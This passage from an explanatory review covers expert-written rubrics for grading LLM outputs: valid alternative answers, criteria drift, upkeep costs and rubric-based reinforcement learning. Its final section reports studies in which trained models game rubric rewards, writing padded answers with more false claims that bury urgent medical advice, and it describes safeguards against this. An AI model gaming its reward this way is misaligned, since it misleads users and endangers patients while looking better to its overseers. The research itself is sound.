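Lists can also penalise a good answer that takes a different approach. German examiners are not allowed to mark a defensible, well-argued legal solution as wrong, and Nagl works out what this rule implies for a points scheme. The same arithmetic applies to the town's water if a list gives 4 points for deciding whether trihalomethane levels call for a new disinfectant and 6 for planning the switch safely, including lead tests. A report might show convincingly that the town can meet the legal limit by removing more organic matter before it adds chlorine. That report would recommend against switching and have no switch to plan, so it would score 4/10.

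Leaving out the 6 points that don't apply would give the report 4/4, which is too generous because it took less work than a report that plans the switch well. Nagl solves this by writing a separate path for the alternative. A report that rejects the switch could then earn the 6 points by showing that the treatment works, what it costs and how the town would monitor it. If an answer takes a path nobody foresaw, Nagl would send it to a human examiner. DEER's prompt, by contrast, gives the guidance absolute priority.

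Nagl found no study that had deliberately tested how often LLM judges penalise valid alternatives, so the rate is unknown. Some indirect evidence comes from BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases in which an LLM judge compares answers with a reference solution. The judge disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning from the reference.

### Criteria that change during grading

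Experts may not know all their criteria until they have read some answers. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues described this as "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria. A specialist who has never seen the dialysis mistake in a report may not think to list it, but may add it right after reading a report that contains it.

Yang and colleagues tested whether experts recognise quality that a finished rubric doesn't capture. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions on matters such as depth and precision. For each task, practising lawyers either scored the answers with a rubric that other legal experts had written and reviewed, or compared the answers in pairs. The lawyers preferred the answer of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, while their rubric scores favoured it only 54.2%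 of the time, with ties counted as half. Answers of different quality got the same score on individual rubric criteria about three-quarters of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

The better answers were also longer, which weakens the evidence that lists miss what experts value. In a follow-up with the lengths reversed, Yang and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance. Without it, the lawyers' 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since careful legal work often takes more words. The rubrics also weren't designed to measure the qualities the researchers varied, so rubrics aimed at those qualities might have done better.

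The ethnographic study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) shows how criteria develop in practice. It followed a university team building a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. One researcher joined the team for 12 weeks and observed it for 70.8 hours. The developers and teaching experts wrote the evaluation criteria together and regularly discussed rubric revisions at the weekly meetings. The team combined expert reviews, developers' own judgment and scores from an LLM judge.

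The experts knew a lot about teaching but struggled to design criteria because they knew little about AI. They also grew tired of repetitive tasks and worried about having their knowledge built into training data. They stayed involved because they trusted the institution and had a chance to shape a tool for their own community. This was one small team at one university, so other projects may go differently. Still, their experience suggests that subject knowledge alone doesn't prepare someone to write guidance for a judge, and that repeatedly revising lists may wear experts out.

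Revising a list also makes old and new scores hard to compare. Nagl's solution is to number each version, record the change and regrade every answer that the old version affected. Regrading costs much less with an LLM judge than with human graders. Han and colleagues scored reports from 16 systems on each DEER task. Regrading one task's 16 reports after a correction would cost about $8 to $16 with an LLM judge, while an expert would need 24 hours.

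### Cost and upkeep

Most of the work in providing guidance is writing it. Sharma and colleagues put more than 2,800 hours of human labour into ResearchRubrics. That is about 1.1 hours for each of its 2,593 items and 28 hours for each of its 101 tasks, though the total probably includes more than writing the rubrics. Rubrics can take much less time. According to Nagl, each task in PLawBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, took about three expert hours, including its rubric.

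Whether a list is worth writing depends on how many answers it will help to grade. A list that takes 28 hours per task uses as much expert time as grading 19 DEER reports by hand (an hour and a half each), which is more than the 16 that Han and colleagues scored per task. A list that takes three hours uses as much time as grading two. A list that takes longer to write therefore needs to stay in use for longer, and some of its contents may become outdated in that time.

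For example, a regulator might lower the limit for trihalomethanes. If an element gives the old limit, a report that correctly uses the new one fails it, and an outdated report passes. This would penalize systems that find the new limit by searching the web. An element that refers only to "the current legal limit" doesn't go out of date, but the judge has to recall the limit or look it up. Updating the number helps only if the judge applies it, and a judge may not apply a number that conflicts with what it learned in training.

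Changes in professional guidelines are harder to handle because they can affect many elements at once. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a suggestion that medical benchmarks should rely on version-controlled clinical guidelines instead of individual experts' opinions. If a list gave the source and date of each element, then when a guideline changed, the list's maintainer could find every element that depends on it. This wouldn't work for elements based on a specialist's own experience, so another specialist would need to review those from time to time. There seem to be no published figures on how quickly lists go out of date or what it costs to maintain them.

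### Training models on the list

Developers can also use a list to train a model. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge marks each answer against the rubric items, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of prompts, the model learns whatever raises the score, which may not be what the rubric writers wanted.

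Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, then had three leading models judge it against the original. In the medical run that used the stronger judge for training, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
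|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more incorrect claims. This fits the imbalance in the rubrics, since added material earned points and errors lost few. However, the raters were models, and their instructions for judging without rubrics were to mark down padding and pay special attention to false claims. Human experts might have judged the longer answers less harshly.

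*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to expert judgment by using physician-written criteria that played no part in training. With training, a medical model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. When the untrained model's answers were edited to recommend a risky, unnecessary test, the reward did not fall, because no rubric item penalized it. Removing the most important advice lowered the reward by less than one point out of 100.

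In the same study, however, judges without a rubric preferred the trained models for dialogue and creative writing. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study also preferred the trained model's research plans, perhaps because the general guidelines in its reward discouraged padding. Training on rubrics can therefore improve a model's output, but a higher rubric score isn't enough to show that it has.

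Researchers have tested several safeguards:

- A better judge during training roughly halved the loss of overall quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It couldn't remove the loss completely, because even a perfect judge can't penalise what the rubric leaves out.
- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related items so that a group earns points only if the answer meets all of them, and adds a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the rubric score, but the untrained model still did better on those criteria.
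- Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, compare answers on each dimension of quality separately, so that a dimension with many items doesn't dominate. They also learn missing dimensions from overall preferences. Both changes improved results in chat, science and medicine.
- *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers, which lets the rubric respond to new faults as they appear.
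- Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, link each rubric item to a step in a mathematical solution and reward the correct final answer separately. Under ordinary rubric training, 48.1% of solutions to one set of competition problems got stuck in repeated self-correction. The new method reduced this to 26.5% and also raised accuracy.

Developers can also watch for the problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the scores suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge's mistakes. But if both judges use the same rubric, both will miss errors it doesn't cover, so developers would also need experts to read some of the answers without the rubric.
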